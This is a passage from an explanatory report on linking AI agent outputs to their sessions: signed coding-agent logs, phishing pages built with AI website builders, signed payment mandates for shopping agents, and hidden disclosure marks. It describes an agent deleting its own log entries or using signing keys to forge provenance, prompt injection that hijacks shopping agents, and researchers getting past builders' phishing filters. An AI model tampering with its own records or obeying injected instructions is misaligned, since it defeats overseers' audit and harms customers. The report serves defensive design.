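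The engineer can trace the sessions to a person by reading the owner field, which holds a login or an email address. When several agents share a key, which Otsuka and colleagues found to be common, this field may identify whoever manages the key rather than the person who typed the prompt.

The records may be more useful for stopping harm when someone searches them in the other direction, from session logs to releases. If a company learns that an attacker has compromised a tool, it can list every session log that mentions the tool, find the statements that cite those logs, and hold back or withdraw the affected releases. This search requires an index of the logs, which the basic design does not include, and it helps only organisations that keep such records.

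### What a valid signature leaves open

The gate catches later edits to a stored log, but deletion is harder to deal with. If a log is deleted but its statement remains, investigators can still see that the session existed and which tools and models it used. Kainan and Hershman count this as an advantage for companies that have to erase personal data. But a gate that checks every log would then refuse to release the same commit again. If the statement is deleted too, the commit cannot be distinguished from one that never had evidence. The gate would block future releases of that commit but would not affect a program already running.

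The signature also doesn't show that the list of sessions is complete. Suppose Ada had used a fourth session, in a tool that the runtime does not monitor, to write the part that later failed. The statement would list only the other three and still pass every check. Kainan and Hershman warn that for an uncaptured session "absence is not a pass", but their gate has no record of how many sessions there should have been, so it can act on this only when a whole statement or a cited log is missing.

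A signature also does not make the contents true. In one of the paper's examples, after the agent writes `rate_limit.py`, the log records the file's digest as the SHA-256 digest of an empty file, even though a review agent in another example counts 42 added lines in the same commit. The digest is presumably a placeholder, but a real statement with the same mistake would have an equally valid signature, and none of the gate's standard checks would compare the log with the committed file.

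The first session ended almost 19 minutes before the runtime signed the statement. The session's log includes the identifier of a commit that did not exist until 09:10:44, so some program must have added to the log after the session ended. Any other change to the file during that time would have gone unnoticed, because the digest would have been computed from the changed file.

### Keeping the log and the key away from the agent

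A coding agent can usually run commands and edit files, often with the same permissions as its user. If the log is an ordinary file on the same machine, the agent could delete the record of a tool call before the runtime computes the digest. If it can also use the signing key, it could produce a valid statement linking any commit to any sessions. A prompt injection could instruct an agent to do this even if the agent has no harmful aims of its own.

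Kainan and Hershman therefore require a deployment to keep both the log store and the signing key beyond the reach of the agent's tools. This is easier for a cloud agent such as GitHub's, whose operator can keep the log and the key on different machines, than for an agent on a developer's laptop. The point of capture is still exposed, because it is in the harness, which they include in the agent's "blast radius", meaning everything the agent can influence. A proxy on another machine would be harder to interfere with, but it records only the traffic that passes through it.

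The harness can shorten the time that changes to a chained, tamper-evident log go unnoticed by regularly sending the log's latest digest to an outside party. *AUDITA* (2026), a design for auditing groups of agents, lists several older refinements to such logs. History trees let a reader verify one entry without downloading the whole log. Forward-secure logs keep replacing their key, so someone who steals the current key cannot rewrite earlier entries. Other methods can detect when a server shows different readers different versions of a log.

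These protections add little processing time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes for each event in a chained log. A run with a thousand events would add half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would add half a terabyte, not counting the full text of the sessions. The paper also recommends storing a digest of the full transcript whenever an agent condenses its history to save space, since the condensed version may omit identifiers and instructions. None of these measures protects against an entry that was false when the harness wrote it.

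### Other designs for session records

Agentic Process Evidence links sessions to their result but leaves much of each log in the harness's own format. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), an IETF draft first published in February, proposes a common format for recording sessions. The format has separate entries for messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events, and a signature can cover the whole record.

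An early version, Birkholz and Heldt's *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (2026), shows why a common format might help. It is based on 1,452 sessions from five coding agents. Four of the agents recorded a session identifier, in three different forms. The fifth, Cursor, logged no identifier, timestamps or model name, so the conversion software had to generate an identifier, which would be of little use for finding the session in the provider's records.

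The draft's link to the finished code is weaker than JFrog's. The commit in a record is optional and identifies the state of the repository at the time of the session, which is often the commit before the agent's work. Another optional part lists which lines came from which conversation, much as Agent Trace does, and uses SHA-256 by default for its content hashes. In the version of August 31, Birkholz and colleagues had still not tested this part on real sessions. The two proposals could work together if a JFrog statement cited logs in the IETF format.

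The Agentic Process Evidence draft warns that an agent in control of its own recording can leave out or falsify entries, although slides about the draft for an IETF meeting promised "cryptographic proof" that the recorded behaviour was the actual behaviour. The draft provides a separate field for the recording software, so that readers can judge whether to trust it. It also warns that a signer can later blame a false record on a stolen key. To make this harder, it recommends registering signatures with an independent service that can confirm when it received them. Kainan and Hershman's design doesn't include this step.

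The draft also covers privacy in much more detail. A session record can contain passwords, customer data, or guesses about a user's health. Even when the contents are encrypted, the record's outer label can show the session identifier, the agent's vendor, and the session's start and end times. People who receive copies of the same record can match them by the signature. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that a malicious prompt preserved in a log can take effect when another AI system reads it. This is a risk for the model that checks logs in JFrog's design. A related IETF draft would put these records inside vCon, a format for storing conversations that has its own redaction procedures.

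Academic designs extend the record to other stages. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before each action, so the system can refuse a harmful step during the session, whereas a release gate acts only afterwards. The check and its tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. When ordinary logs were missing, the researchers could still partly recover information about who was responsible. However, they found 617 security problems in six prominent open-source agent projects, which suggests that many agents lack the basic protection a trustworthy log needs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single ledger for the model's own history, covering fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), deployment and monitoring. This could help investigators work out whether a harmful change resulted from a prompt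 or from an earlier alteration to the model. The paper includes a proof of concept in Python.

The law does not yet require any of these links. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for certain high-risk systems, normally kept for at least six months. But as Kainan and Hershman note, the Act does not define a format for agent sessions, and its rules for high-risk systems do not automatically apply to a tool that a company uses to develop another product.

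## Phishing sites made with AI website builders

A phisher who uses an AI website builder leaves a record of the session that produced the phishing page, even though no phisher will sign one. These builders turn a typed description into a working website, and most also put the site online. One company then holds the prompts, the code, the account and the live page, so it can trace a phishing page to its session more easily than almost anyone else.

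### Lovable and v0

From February 2025, the security company Proofpoint detected tens of thousands of malicious web addresses a month on Lovable, a popular AI website builder. The figure is from its 2025 report *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*, which uses data from the email Proofpoint screens for its customers. The number of sites is unknown because one site can have several addresses.

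The largest campaign that Proofpoint describes sent hundreds of thousands of emails to more than 5,000 organisations. Links in the emails led to a Lovable page with an arithmetic CAPTCHA. Anyone who solved it was sent to a fake Microsoft login page hosted elsewhere, which stole passwords and the codes and cookies that would let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication. Other Lovable pages imitated a cryptocurrency service or offered an invoice that installed malware.

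In June 2025, nearly 3,500 emails led to a fake UPS page that collected personal details, card numbers and text-message codes and posted them to a Telegram channel. Proofpoint traced the page to "ups-flow-harvester", a project on the AI website builder Lovable. The project came from a free account, so any other user could copy ("remix") it and change the branding or Telegram details by typing a request. Proofpoint also made working phishing sites with Lovable, using one or two prompts.

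After Proofpoint reported its findings, Lovable removed the UPS project. It also matched the reports to a group of phishing sites that its own staff had already found, and took down one cluster of hundreds of domains within the week.

*Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites* (De la Hoz, 2025) described similar abuse of v0, a website builder made by the web hosting company Vercel. Okta, which sells login systems, found copies of several brands' sign-in pages. The attackers had also stored the copied logos on Vercel's servers, which helps a page avoid filters that look for files from scattered or suspicious sources. Axios' *Hackers abuse generative AI tool to create phishing sites in 30 seconds* (2025) reported that one of the pages copied Okta's own login portal. Okta's researchers reproduced the technique but published no count of sites. Vercel blocked access to the pages Okta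 had identified and worked with Okta on ways to report more. According to Firstpost, the attackers made new sites imitating other technology companies during the investigation.

### How many sites there are

Later counts show rapid growth, but they measure different things. *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut*, by Netcraft, a company that finds and removes phishing sites, gives monthly figures for two unnamed platforms. Rubín, Kramár and Zíka (2025) studied 40 builders in *VibeScams* and counted the malicious sites that their employer, the security company Gen, blocked for its users. The security company Trend Micro counted fake CAPTCHA pages in 2025. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* includes every service that gives customers a web address under its own domain, whether or not it offers AI tools.

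| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Netcraft | Monthly reports about one builder | Under 250 in January 2025, over 4,000 in October 2025 |
| Netcraft | Monthly attacks with AI tools on another platform | About 10 a year earlier, over 1,500 in March 2026 |
| Rubín and colleagues | AI-generated sites blocked | About 140,000 from January to August 2025 |
| Trend Micro | Fake CAPTCHA pages, by host | 52 on Vercel, 43 on Lovable, 3 on Netlify |
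| Cybercrime Information Center | Phishing attacks on such shared addresses | 202,585 in the year to April 2025, 432,990 in the year after |

Nearly half of the sites that Gen blocked were ordinary phishing pages, and about a quarter were designed to steal cryptocurrency. Every example address that Rubín and colleagues print is on a builder's own domain, so the count may miss many sites that had moved to other domains.

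Phishing on services that offer shared addresses more than doubled in a year, but so did phishing as a whole. These services' share stayed at about 10%, which is a reason not to attribute too much of the growth to AI. The Cybercrime Information Center counted another 102,947 phishing attacks on these services from May to July 2026. In *Phishing Landscape 2026*, Strutt and Piscitello (2026) explain that phishers like these addresses because companies' filters trust the host's name, and that AI tools such as Vercel's v0 are a further attraction. A Vercel address alone doesn't show that a page was made with v0, since Vercel also hosts sites that people wrote by hand or built with other tools.

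The abuse has continued. *Steal Smarter, Not Harder* (DeHarty, 2026) describes sites built with v0 for fake job interviews at Nike and Adidas, which end at a fake Facebook or Google login. In December, *Reputation Radar #22* (2026) reported phishing pages made with Hugging Face's own site builder.

### What the builder can see

If a page that imitates a bank's login form is at one of Lovable's own addresses, Lovable can use the address to find the project and the account behind it. Lovable stores the project's code, and the project's chat history contains the prompts. Similarly, when v0 users have a problem, Vercel's support staff ask them for the address of their chat.

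As long as a phishing page stays on the builder's servers, its address identifies it, so the page needs no hidden mark. The phisher cannot remove this identifier without taking the page offline. It is also hard to forge, although someone who has stolen an account can publish under the victim's name.

The project may also contain leads that visitors can't see. If a page is only a CAPTCHA that forwards people to another site, its code has to contain or fetch that site's address. If a page sends card numbers to Telegram, its code or settings must identify the channel.

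Remixing, or copying another user's project, makes the link between a site and the session that created it less accurate. If a phisher remixes a harmless parcel-tracking page and adds a form for card numbers, most of the prompts that shaped the page are in the original author's project, and only the last few are in the phisher's. In a notice about the abuse of free credits, Lovable advised users to remix only projects from trusted sources, "to avoid undesired enforcement".

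The account may not identify a person either. Netcraft found that some builders ask only for an email address, and that most accept free webmail. A phisher who reaches the limit of a free account can open another, or pay with a prepaid card. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found phishing pages on a builder that required no email or phone verification. By contrast, criminals who rent phishing kits usually pay a monthly fee, which police can try to trace.

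### From a report to removal

Lovable's *Phishing/Fraud Report* tells people to email the company's abuse team the page's address, a description of the problem and any evidence. The bank would add its real website's address and proof that it owns the brand. Lovable's staff then investigate. If they confirm a violation, they promise to act within 24 hours, and sooner for active phishing. They suspend the project and email its owner, who can appeal.

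The staff can do all of this without reading the prompts, because they can see that the page copies the bank's login form. A host that has never heard of the builder can do the same. It matters little to the bank's customers whether an agent or a person wrote the code.

After a phishing page is taken down, the builder can still use its session link to list every other project in the same account and check them before anyone receives an email with a link to them. This would find all of a phisher's 20 pages if they were in one account, but only four if they were spread evenly over five accounts. To find the other 16, the builder would have to compare the projects themselves, for example by searching for the same Telegram channel or a shared template. Proofpoint doesn't say how many accounts were behind the cluster of hundreds of domains, or what connected them.

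*A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) found that, among earlier website builders, Weebly, Wix and two other services responded to reports and removed both the site and the user's account, while others were much less responsive.

Hosting companies still respond unevenly to reports of scam sites. *ReDence* (2026) reported 4,042 scam websites of many kinds to the 71 companies hosting them. Within seven days, 26 companies confirmed that the reports had helped them take down 583 sites, 18 only acknowledged the message, and 27 didn't answer. The share of sites offline rose from 17.7% to 41.3%, though some may have disappeared for other reasons.

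The short life of phishing sites also limits what an investigation of the account can achieve. Netcraft puts its median takedown time at 33 minutes. The phishing domains studied in *INFERMAL* (2025) stayed up for only about an hour on average, so an answer after 24 hours would often come too late. Removing a single site may also set its owner back very little, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown*. DeHarty makes the same point about v0, where a phisher can generate another page. It therefore makes sense for a builder to remove the page first and investigate the account afterwards.

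### Custom domains and exported code

A phisher who pays for Lovable can remove its "Edit with Lovable" badge and use their own web address while Lovable continues to host the site. The bank's fraud team would then see an unfamiliar address with no mention of Lovable, but Lovable's records would be as complete as before and would probably include a payment.

Exporting the code makes a site even harder to link to the session that created it. Lovable lets users on every plan, even the free one, copy a project to a code repository such as GitHub, and other hosting companies can publish it from there. Lovable advertises this option, and honest customers have good reasons to want it. Rubín and colleagues note that many builders let users download a design and continue working on it locally, for example by asking another model to add the part that steals passwords. The builder's chat history would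 then include the request for a login page but not the request for the password-stealing code.

| Where the page runs | What an outsider sees | Who can remove it | Who can find the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's own address | Builder's name, perhaps a badge | Builder | Builder |
| Custom domain, builder still hosts it | Ordinary address; the network may point to the builder | Builder | Builder |
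| Custom domain, another host | Ordinary address, perhaps a leftover tag | New host | Builder, if it can match the code to a project |

The new host knows which of its customers uploaded the page, which is enough to remove it. But it has no record of the prompts or signed build record, and it usually has no reason to know that a website builder was involved.

For a custom domain, the bank can also complain to the registrar, the company that sold the web address. The evidence that this helps is weak. In the INFERMAL study, researchers reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars. The reported domains stayed up for an average of 70 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for domains the researchers had not reported. They suggest that registrars may already have been acting on lists of suspicious domains, or that other people may have reported the same sites.

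Some exported pages keep a trace of the builder. Malwarebytes' *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (2026) describes a fake copy of the security company's own website on a domain registered in 2019. The page took payments through PayPal and hid the merchant's name. Its code still contained a meta tag, a line that browsers do not display, pointing to the builder v0. Malwarebytes requested the domain's removal and contacted the vendor.

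The tag suggested which tool had made the page, but Malwarebytes mentions no project or account in it. A phisher could have deleted the tag or copied it from another site to mislead investigators. Netcraft has also found leftover text from the AI in finished pages, sometimes including the model's own warning about phishing. According to Netcraft, an AI-generated site without such text or the builder's web address can look like any other.

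The original project may still exist on the builder's servers. If the bank sent Lovable a copy of the exported page, Lovable could search its projects for an unusual phrase or the Telegram channel used in the page. This would take more work than looking up an address, and the bank would first have to guess which of the dozens of builders to ask.

### The builder and the model provider

The link to the session can also be lost between the builder and the company whose model writes the code. DeHarty says that Vercel combines several AI models and that another builder, DeepSite, uses Gemini and GPT. A builder that buys access to a model is an operator, so the provider's log may contain the full request for a fake bank login page but identify only the builder.

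If the provider's safety team notices the request, it can block that one answer, warn the builder or suspend the builder's account. A suspension would also cut off all the builder's other users. Anthropic (2026) says it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but an account ban can't target one user of a builder unless the builder sends the provider an identifier for each user.

To complete the chain, the two companies have to match their records. The provider can give the time of the call and its request number, and the builder can look up which project made that call, if both still have their logs. A builder could make this easier by attaching a random code for each user to its requests. The builder could trace the code to an account, and the provider could recognise repeated abuse by the same user without learning the user's name, unless the user had several accounts, each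 with its own code.

This match adds little for a page on the builder's own servers, because the builder already has the prompts and the account. It would be more useful for an exported page of unknown origin. If the provider could find the request in its logs, it could tell investigators which builder to ask.

De la Hoz found public copies of v0's software on GitHub, which anyone can run. A phisher who connects such a copy to a commercial model needs an account with the model's provider, so the provider's log identifies that account without any records from a website builder. If the phisher instead runs an open-weight model on their own computer, neither a builder nor a model provider has a log.

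### Screening and wrongful suspensions

Builders prefer to stop phishing sites before anyone visits them. Lovable told Proofpoint that in July 2025 it had begun checking prompts as users typed them and scanning published projects every day. The next month, its head of security wrote in *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security* (Andriushchenko, 2025) that the system checked content against more than a dozen of its own policies and blocked about 1,000 projects a day. Staff had taken down over 300 more sites in two weeks. Lovable later gave the security company Guardio the job of scanning every new site on the platform. Guardio had criticised Lovable in April 2025 as easy for criminals to use.

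Vercel has published less detail. Its security chief, Ty Sbano, told Axios that it was investing in systems and partnerships to detect abuse quickly.

Despite these measures, phishing pages can still be made with some AI website builders. Netcraft reported in 2026 that the builders' prompt filters were inconsistent in its tests, which produced two working phishing pages, one imitating a postal service and the other a streaming service. DeHarty got v0 to generate a realistic Microsoft sign-in page without creating an account. Phishing is hard to detect from the prompt because a company's own designer might ask for exactly the same page. The clearest signs of fraud are the page's address and where it sends the passwords. The builder may not have this information until the user publishes the site, and never gets it if the user exports the code first.

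Screening also blocks legitimate projects. In *Project Blocked/Taken Down*, Lovable promises to restore those wrongly flagged and asks owners to explain what their projects do. Lovable gives no error rate, but if 1% of its 1,000 daily blocks were mistakes, ten owners a day would have to appeal. In March, the owner of a study-guide site complained in topical.pro's forum post *URGENT* (2026) that Google's hosting service Firebase had suspended the site for phishing, although it had no login form and asked for no personal information. The site mentioned exam boards by name, which the owner thought harmless.

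In such a dispute, the accused owner can cite the session log in an appeal. A chat history that shows weeks of work on revision notes is better evidence of good faith than the finished page. Firebase would have no such history for a site that somebody built elsewhere and uploaded.

But this only works if the builder keeps everyone's prompts, and a fault can expose them. *Lovable BOLA Exposure, What to Rotate Before You Wait for a Bulletin* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes a reported flaw that let anyone with a free account read other users' source code, database passwords and AI chat histories in projects created before about November 2025. Lovable denied that this was a breach and said it had reversed a change that made the chats of public projects visible.

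## Purchases made by agents: signed payment mandates

When an agent buys something, the companies involved have a reason to keep good records, because one of them may have to bear the loss if the customer refuses to pay. Suppose a customer disputes a $199 charge for a pair of shoes, telling the bank that the shopping agent had no instructions to buy them. The merchant has the order, the card network has the amount and the merchant's name, and the company that runs the agent has the conversation. In an ordinary online purchase, the merchant could at least show that someone clicked "buy" on its website, but here the agent placed the order.

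Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide evidence in disputes over purchases made by agents. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the card issuer among the parties that could be at fault. AP2's main tool is the mandate, a signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay. The card networks still have to decide who bears the loss.

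### Who signs what in AP2

The current version of AP2, 0.2, has two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, which supplies the customer's payment details much as a digital wallet does, as well as to the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network. Either mandate can be open, which sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, which authorises one particular cart. According to FARIGATE, whose software checks AP2 mandates, version 0.1 had Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates instead. Some documents still use the old names.

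AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a purchase that the agent completes while the customer is away. The agent first drafts the open mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a program with no language model. The trusted surface shows the customer the terms and signs the mandates after the customer approves, for example with a fingerprint.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two kinds of key for signing the customer's approval. One belongs to a digital credential that an outside issuer has given the customer. The other belongs to the agent company, which vouches that the customer agreed. If the agent company's key was used and the customer later denies having agreed, the only signature on the approval comes from the company whose agent is in dispute.

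The agent then fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and prices. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. The open mandates identify this key so that nobody else can use them. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandates and issues a payment token. The agent sends the merchant the token and the Checkout Mandates.

| Record | Main contents | Whose key signs it |
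|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Acceptable items and merchants, agent's public key | Customer's or agent company's |
| Open Payment Mandate | Price limit, allowed payees, digest of the open Checkout Mandate, agent's public key | Customer's or agent company's |
| Checkout | Items, prices, total | Merchant's |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The checkout and its digest | Agent's |
| Closed Payment Mandate | Payee, amount, card reference, digest of the checkout | Agent's |
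| Receipts | Acceptance or refusal, digest of the closed mandate | Merchant's for the goods, processor's for the payment |

If the customer is present, open mandates are unnecessary. The trusted surface shows the customer the finished cart and signs the closed mandates directly.

### One purchase with a $200 limit

The *Payment Mandate* and *Checkout Mandate* pages of the AP2 specification contain matching examples of a purchase. The open mandates let the agent buy one pair of women's size 9 shoes from a shop called Demo Merchant for up to $200, and they expire after an hour. The agent finds the shoes for $199.

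The credential provider confirms that the signatures are valid, that Demo Merchant is an allowed payee, and that 19,900 cents is between 0 and 20,000. The merchant computes the digest of its latest checkout, compares it with the digest in the closed Checkout Mandate, and checks that the shoes are on the approved list. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout, and the sale goes through because all the checks pass.

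Suppose the cart also contains a $15 pair of socks, for a total of $214. If someone adds the socks after the agent has signed, the new checkout has a different digest from the one in the mandate, and the merchant has to refuse the order. If the agent adds the socks itself and signs new closed mandates, the digests match, but the credential provider finds that 21,400 cents is over the limit and issues no token.

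If the addition is instead a pair of laces costing only 50 cents, the total is $199.50, and the credential provider approves the payment because it does not see the items. The merchant's item check then fails because the laces aren't on the list. A dishonest merchant could skip this check and take the money, but AP2's dispute procedure repeats the check.

That procedure requires both mandates and both receipts. Both closed mandates contain the digest of the checkout, so a bank can tell that they belong together. AP2 does not specify how long anyone has to keep these records or how to request them. A bank that has only the Payment Mandate has to get the contents of the cart from the merchant or the agent company. The mandates also cannot show whether the shoes arrived. *VCAP-AP2* (Stone, 2026) proposes combining the mandates with evidence of delivery.

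### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed a similar design with Google, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), and published it in March 2026 as a draft at version 0.1. It has three layers. The first is a credential, signed by the credential provider, that connects the customer's email address and the last four digits of the card to a key on the customer's device. This credential is valid for about a year. The device key signs the second layer, which contains the customer's limits and the agent's public key. This layer is valid for between 24 hours and 30 days if the agent is to act alone. The agent signs the third layer when it buys something, and that layer is valid for about five minutes. One half goes to the card network and the other to the merchant.

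Unlike AP2, Verifiable Intent always starts from a credential for the customer's card, so the agent company cannot sign the approval in the customer's place. Software can enforce the amount, the payee and the merchant, but a product's size, colour and brand are only descriptive, so automatic checks may miss mistakes in them.

In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) promises that the record will help all parties resolve disputes quickly and fairly, but the specification does not cover dispute resolution or key management.

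### Signed web requests and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Before a merchant checks a mandate, it must decide whether to let the agent into its online shop. Many merchants block bots, and a shopping agent looks much like one. Websites have usually recognised bots by IP address and self-reported name, and a bot can fake both.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol addresses this problem. Visa launched it on October 14, 2025, with the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and, according to Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*, twelve partners, including Shopify and Stripe. The protocol builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing chosen parts of a web request, and Web Bot Auth, a proposal for using such signatures to identify bots and agents. Mastercard's payment programme for agents, Agent Pay, also uses both.

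Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, give a sample request from an agent that is browsing a shop. In simplified form, its signature contains the following:

```
covers:     site name, path of the page
created:    00:00:00
expires:    01:00:00
key:        poqkLGiy...
algorithm:  Ed25519
nonce:      e8N7S2MF...
tag:        web-bot-auth
```

To check the signature, the merchant, or Cloudflare on its behalf, uses the request and these settings to rebuild the text that the agent signed. It then looks up the key's name in a public directory and verifies the signature with the public key listed there. Visa and Mastercard each run a directory of the agents they have registered. In their versions, the tag also shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.

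If an attacker copies a valid request and sends it again, Cloudflare rejects it. Each request contains a nonce, a random value that the agent uses only once, and Cloudflare keeps a list of recent nonces. It no longer needs to remember a nonce after an hour, because the request has expired by then. The attacker also can't use the signature at another shop or on another page, because the signature covers the site's name and the path.

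The sample signature does not cover the body of the request or the query string, the part of a web address after the question mark. It therefore does not cover any customer identifiers in the query string, where Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) allows agents to send them. Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration* explains that the agent uses the same private key to sign the customer and payment data separately.

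Merchants need public keys for AP2 mandates as well. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping protocol that works with AP2, the merchant finds the key either in the agent platform's published profile or in the customer's payment credential. If the merchant can't find a key, it has to return an error.

### From the authorisation to the session

Suppose the customer in the shoe example complains that they asked for a size 8. The mandates list size 9, and every check passes. The records show that someone approved a size 9 on the trusted surface, but only the session log could show whether the customer typed the wrong number, the agent misread the request, or hidden text on a web page misled the agent.

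Payment mandates therefore link a purchase to an authorisation, and often to an agent company, but not to the session in which the agent decided to buy. This may be enough for a card network, which can rule that whoever approved a purchase has to pay for it. But the agent company needs the session to find out why an agent bought the wrong thing, and an investigator needs it to determine whether someone hijacked the agent.

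None of the three designs has a documented field that names the session in the agent company's log.

| | AP2 | Verifiable Intent | Trusted Agent Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it mainly proves | Approval of a purchase or its limits | The same, from a customer with a card credential | That a registered agent sent the request |
| Time limit | One hour in the example | Up to 30 days for the limits, about five minutes for the purchase | One hour in Cloudflare's sample |
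| Session identifier | None in either mandate | None in Mastercard's outline | Mentioned by Visa, apparently a nonce |

Visa describes each signature in the protocol as including "a unique session identifier" to prevent reuse, but in Cloudflare's list of the signature's fields, the field for this is the nonce. The nonce changes with every request, so a session with fifty requests has fifty nonces, and each can be traced to the session only if the agent company has logged it.

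The omission is partly deliberate. AP2 lists customers' prompts among the information it is meant to protect, and a merchant doesn't need to know why a customer wants a product. But a random session identifier would not reveal the prompts.

An agent company can link a purchase to its session without changing the AP2 specification. AP2 already has the agent store the mandates and the receipt after a successful purchase. If the company files them with the session log, it can look up the session by the checkout's digest. It could also generate a new agent key for each session, so that the public key in the mandate would identify the session. A key shared by all its agents would identify only the company.

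The mandate itself could also carry a session identifier, since AP2 allows additional properties. The identifier could not go among the customer's conditions, because merchants must reject any mandate with a condition their software doesn't recognise.

Even then, a purchase may involve more than one session. A customer might ask an agent to buy concert tickets when they go on sale, and the agent might find them three weeks later in a new session. Because the customer approved the purchase in the earlier session and the agent chose the particular seats in the later one, a useful record would name both sessions.

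Other proposals also leave this gap open. *Cedulon* (September 2026), an IETF draft that does not claim the IETF's endorsement, argues that agent payments still lack a common audit layer. It calls for software to be able to check whether a policy allowed the payment, which offer the payment was for, and what the seller delivered, but not which session the payment came from.

### Stolen keys and misled agents

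The damage from a stolen key depends on whose it is. A thief who steals an agent's key also needs an open mandate that names that key, and can then spend only within the mandate's limits. Theft of the agent company's key is far more dangerous if merchants accept that key as proof of customers' approval, because the thief could write new mandates for any of those customers. AP2 therefore requires the company to keep its key where the agent cannot access it.

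If a thief steals a key for signing web requests, Visa or Mastercard can remove it from the directory, although a checker that has stored a copy may keep accepting it for a while. Removing the key can also stop a malfunctioning agent from using it at any merchant that relies on the directory, without anyone having to find the session first. But if all of an agent company's customers depend on that key, they all lose access.

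A misled agent is harder to stop because its signatures are genuine. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The limits the customer sets in the mandate are supposed to contain the damage. If the mandate allows any of ten pairs of shoes under $200, a malicious web page can make the agent buy the worst pair, but not a $900 watch.

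AP2 defines two conditions for carts, one for merchants and one for items, and neither covers the delivery address. A hijacked agent could order the right shoes at the right price and have them sent to a stranger. A merchant's ordinary fraud checks might catch this. AP2 also lets others define more conditions.

A hijacked agent could also use one open mandate for two orders of $199 each. AP2 forbids this, but it leaves it to the part of the agent that contains the language model to obey the rule, and a prompt injection can hijack that part. Credential providers and card networks are allowed to reject the second order, but they don't have to.

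The agent also writes the text that the customer approves. If a web page has caused it to put the wrong shop in the mandate, the trusted surface will display the wrong shop. A customer in a hurry may approve it, producing a valid signature for a purchase they did not want.

### Linking a person's purchases

Signed records of every purchase could let companies build a detailed profile of a customer. AP2 and Verifiable Intent address this with selective disclosure, which lets the holder of a signed record reveal some fields and hide the rest. Both use the SD-JWT format, which IETF's *SD-JWT VC* (2026) also builds on.

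For each field that may need hiding, the signer adds a random value, the salt, and computes

*d* = digest(salt, field)

The signed record contains only *d*. To reveal the field, the holder sends the salt and the field, and the recipient checks that they produce *d*. Without the salt, a merchant could guess the field by computing the digest of every shoe on the market and seeing which one matched.

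If the customer approved ten pairs of shoes, the agent can show the merchant only the pair it is buying. The trusted surface can also add decoy digests so the merchant can't tell how many alternatives there were. Card networks and credential providers don't receive the list of items unless they have a separate agreement to share it.

Even with selective disclosure, the agent company may see the conversation and the cart, and the credential provider sees every payment it handles, including the payee and the amount. In Verifiable Intent, a merchant needs the public key of the customer's device to check the signature on the limits. If the customer uses the same credential for a year, two merchants could compare keys and discover that they share a customer, even if the email address stays hidden.

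Other parts of these systems help merchants recognise customers. If the customer consents, Visa's protocol can pass a merchant an email address, phone number, loyalty number or card account reference. Mastercard tells merchants to test whether they can link an agent's identity token to a customer account, so that loyalty benefits and personalised prices apply.

### Deployment in 2026

The standards have developed faster than companies have adopted them. In spring 2026, Google and Mastercard contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The Alliance is continuing to develop both. Lumar's *AP2*, a page for website owners, classed AP2 as in early pilots on July 28, 2026. It found that the named early adopters were still using AP2 in trials or behind settings that most customers can't see.

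The card networks' own programmes have made live payments. According to ATXP's *Verifiable Intent*, Mastercard and the bank Santander completed Europe's first live payment by an AI agent in March 2026. ATXP credits the Verifiable Intent design, but the payment may not have used it in full, because when Fourez announced the design on March 5, its integration into Agent Pay was still planned for "the coming months". In June, the unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol Blog reported that Visa had connected its agent payments to ChatGPT.

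## Identifiers and watermarks inside generated files

A card payment leaves records with several companies, but a picture or a code file can reach a stranger with no record attached. In that case, any link to its session has to be inside the file. Since August 2026, California and the EU have required AI providers to put hidden marks in some of the content their systems generate, though neither requires them in code. Both laws are mainly meant to help people recognise AI-generated content, so a mark can comply without identifying the session that produced the content.

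### California's hidden disclosure

California enacted its AI Transparency Act, Senate Bill 942, in September 2024, and three later bills changed it. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved the start date from January 2026 to August 2, 2026, and added duties for online platforms. On September 30, 2026, Senate Bill 1000 rewrote the rules for providers with immediate effect, and Assembly Bill 2713 revised the rules for platforms.

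The text of Senate Bill 1000, available from CalMatters (2026), requires a "latent disclosure" in any image, video or audio that a provider's system creates or alters, apart from minor changes such as cropping. Latent means that people don't notice it but software can read it. For a banner on a website, it might contain the following:

```
provider:    Example AI
system:      Example Image, version 3.1
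time:        14 November 2026, 09:22
identifier:  7f3a91c0...
action:      created
```

The disclosure can contain these details or link to a permanent web page that does. As far as is technically feasible, the disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Each violation costs $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation.

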